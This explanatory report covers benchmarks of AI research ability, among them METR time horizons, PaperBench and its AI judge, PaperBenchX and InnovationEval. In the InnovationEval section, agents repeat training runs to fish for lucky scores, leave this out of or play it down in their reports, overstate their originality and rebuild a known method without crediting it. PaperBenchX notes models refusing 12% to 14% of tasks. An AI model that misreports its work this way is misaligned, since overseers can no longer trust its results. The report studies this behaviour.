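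An agent with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled newcomer five hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct the misunderstanding, which the name invites, that the agent works alone for five hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

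The measure also soon ran short of difficult tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. How long people take on the long tasks is also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

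Later analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

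These neat tasks may not represent research well. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. But agents improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, so there was no sign that messiness would stop their progress.

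In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

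## PaperBench: replicating published papers, and later tests of original research

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released on 2 April 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate a known result. The agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and has to rebuild its experiments from scratch. Replicating each one would take an expert at least several days. Agents on RE-Bench can usually check their score as they work, but on PaperBench they have to work out from the paper what a good replication needs.

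### The task

The agent gets the paper and a note from its authors clarifying details that the text leaves out. It may browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, found 10 violations in 646 runs and scored those runs as zero.

The agent submits a folder of code with one script that runs everything. When the agent's time is up, the testers copy the folder to a clean machine with one GPU and run the script, so that they can tell real results from numbers the agent wrote into a file beforehand. They allowed up to 12 hours for this run, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most of them ran only a small part of the experiments.

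The team chose from papers the conference had selected for a talk or spotlight. It left out papers that need several machines, closed models such as GPT-4 or new data from human participants. It also left out papers whose authors probably could not collaborate, for example because most worked at commercial labs. It then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. These choices keep the benchmark practical but exclude the large training runs that matter most to companies building frontier models.

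### The grading tree

For each paper, two engineers and one of the original authors wrote a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to replicate the whole paper. The next level contains the paper's main contributions, which are divided into smaller parts until each is a single criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these criteria, with 69 in the smallest tree and 1,963 in the largest.

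There are three kinds of criterion, illustrated here from a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when its developers update it.

- Code development (3,674 criteria): the submission contains correct code for a step, such as generating a model's answers on a certain data set and marking them.
- Execution (4,076 criteria): the step ran when the testers ran the script. For instance, the prediction method has run on every model and data set in one of the paper's tables, and the script has recorded the scores.
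- Result match (566 criteria): the outcome agrees with the paper. For instance, the scores show that the prediction method gets worse without one of its components.

Matching the results is what replication means, so the other two kinds exist to give partial credit. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). Each part of the tree also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the other parts on the same branch. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

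$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 2 and 1. A submission meets two of the three equally weighted criteria for the first contribution and one of the two for the second. Its score is (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/2) / 3, or 61%. This score at the top of the tree is called the Replication Score. The benchmark's main result is the average Replication Score over all 20 papers, so a paper with 69 criteria counts as much as one with 1,963.

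### The AI judge

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so PaperBench uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. It grades one criterion at a time, using the paper and the relevant files. If the submission is too long to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads up to ten of them. For a result criterion, it gets the files that the script produced but not the source code.

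To test the judge, the team graded replication attempts for five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. It measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision is the share of the criteria the judge passed that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of the criteria the human graders passed that the judge also passed. If the humans pass 100 criteria and the judge passes 80, including 60 that the humans passed, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67.

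The o3-mini judge had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and cost about $66 per paper. Using o1 instead raised F1 only to 0.84 and cost about $830. The team estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

The judge was much better at checking results (0.94) than at checking code (0.72), which matters in practice because the first agents earned nearly all their points for code. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert, may grade the same submission differently on another occasion, and still needs testing against submissions designed to fool it.

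### The first results

Each model made three attempts at every paper, with up to 12 hours for each. In the standard scaffold, a model could end its run at any time, and all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The team therefore tested three of the models with a second scaffold, which removed the option to stop and repeatedly prompted the model for only the next step. The table gives average Replication Scores in per cent.

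| Model | May stop early | Must use the full time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

The second scaffold nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, so their ranking depends on the scaffold. The team suspected that its new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if the only change had been to stop it from finishing early.

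Scores also varied widely between runs. On one paper about statistical inference, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts with the second scaffold.

The breakdown by kind of criterion shows what these scores consist of (in per cent):

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may stop early | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, full 12 hours | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, full 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
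| Best of three people, on three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

With 12 hours, o1 got a Replication Score of 24.4% despite matching essentially none of the papers' results. It wrote a lot of plausible code but rarely got it to complete the experiments. Even the best human attempts matched few results, so a score of 40% does not mean that someone has reproduced 40% of a paper's findings.

### The human baseline

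The people in the table were among eight participants who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Each of four papers went to three participants, who worked independently. The team matched participants to the papers they felt most confident about, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued, working part-time for up to three more weeks. One of those attempts ended after 24 hours, so the final comparison covers three papers.

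On those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led at first and fell behind after about a day, much as agents did on RE-Bench. But the comparison favours the humans, because their figure is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Becker and a colleague also object that the people had 48 hours, while the agents usually had 12. This probably mattered little for o1. The PaperBench team gave it 36 hours for the comparison with people, and its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. Over all 20 papers, extending its time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Becker accepts that the shorter budget was reasonable for the models of early 2025, but expects that those of April 2026 could make good use of much more time.

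A 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper, while 48 hours of a person's work would cost $4,800 at the $100 an hour that the team assumed for expert graders.

### Scores since 2025

Later PaperBench scores are hard to compare with the first ones, because testers have changed the set of papers, the criteria and the judge.

The team also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code criteria and never runs the code. It needs no GPU and costs about $10 per paper to grade. With the scaffold that made it keep working, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full test. The human baseline of 41.4% is a full-test score, so the 43.4% does not show that o1 beat it. Code-Dev scores also don't predict full scores well, since the correlation between the two for o1 was only 0.48.

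OpenAI uses a different reduced version in its system cards. It covers the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of external data, and the model may not browse the web. In the GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's best model on this test at the time.

In that card, OpenAI based its assessment of self-improvement on four tests: PaperBench, MLE-bench, a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff, and a set of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best model found and explained the cause of these problems only 8% of the time. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 did not reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. It came to the same conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

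Researchers who build scaffolds also use PaperBench. *CLEAR* (November 2026) compared a new scaffold with three others, using GPT-5.4 as the judge for all of them. Using the same judge makes the comparison within the study fair, but GPT-5.4 may be stricter or more lenient than o3-mini, particularly about code.

To show that an agent has passed the human figure, someone would have to run it on the same three papers and grade it in a comparable way. An average over ten or twenty papers would not show this. Given the progress on RE-Bench, the best agents of late 2026 may well score above 41.4%, but that is a guess. Contamination is also a greater risk than it was in 2025. The original code for almost all the papers is online, newer models may have trained on it, and a ban on browsing does not prevent a model from reproducing code from its training data.

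### Replication outside machine learning

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other sciences. It comes from a different developer, UniPat AI, and shares no papers with PaperBench. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. In each task, the agent must reproduce one main claim of a paper using that field's specialist software. Experts first built a working solution for every task, so the tasks are known to be possible. As in PaperBench, the testers rerun the submission on a clean system, but they grade only the output of that run, whereas PaperBench also gives credit for the code itself.

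The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.1% of the available credit on average. But it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 claims, where full reproduction means a score above 90%. On another 71 claims, none of the ten agents scored that high.

Agents now do much better at getting experiments to run, at least in these fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for showing that the results supported the claim. In one task, on a device that couples light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for validating it. A simulation can run without errors and still model the wrong physical system, and the agent may not notice.

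One weakness of the grading is that GPT-5.6 Sol judged every submission, including its own. The scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also partly reflect the work of Claude Opus 5, because the testers gave it the 12% to 14% of tasks that the Fable models refused.

### Beating experts at a given score

A replication has a known answer, but two benchmarks from November 2026 test whether agents can go beyond existing human work, though the tasks still specify what to improve. One of them, REE, has 100 problems in which the agent tries to improve a score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%.

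*Singularity-Bench* (2026) found something similar on six larger tasks in AI engineering, where agents choose how to build a system and the testers try it on realistic workloads. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built reference on all six. Its overall score was 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on the inference task (running a trained model to produce answers). The tasks are still smaller than those that real self-improvement would involve.

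### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, requires AI agents to come up with a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results, from October. The agents had to invent a method for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training. The testers compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access, and started from a strong existing method.

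On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. For example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 53.5. But Sol's method made training much slower. When the testers compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, it achieved only 15% of the gain, or 51.5 points in the example. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier techniques that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

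Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation made a useless change look helpful. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both agents also overstated the originality of their methods. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate cheating, but a person would have to check all of the work before relying on it, which removes some of the benefit of automation.

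A lack of ideas does not fully explain the poor results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered its details. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the testers gave it the text of the paper. All three had the idea available but could not make it work as well as its inventors had, so they had trouble with replication as well as invention.

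The results of REE and InnovationEval seem to conflict, but the two tests differ in more than whether they require a new idea. REE's results come from newer models. SDPO is also a high standard, because it is a published success and many human attempts to invent a training method fail. A group of researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either.

InnovationEval has also used only this one paper so far, and the agents might have done better or worse on another. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with more papers. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI R&D, but they think the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have.
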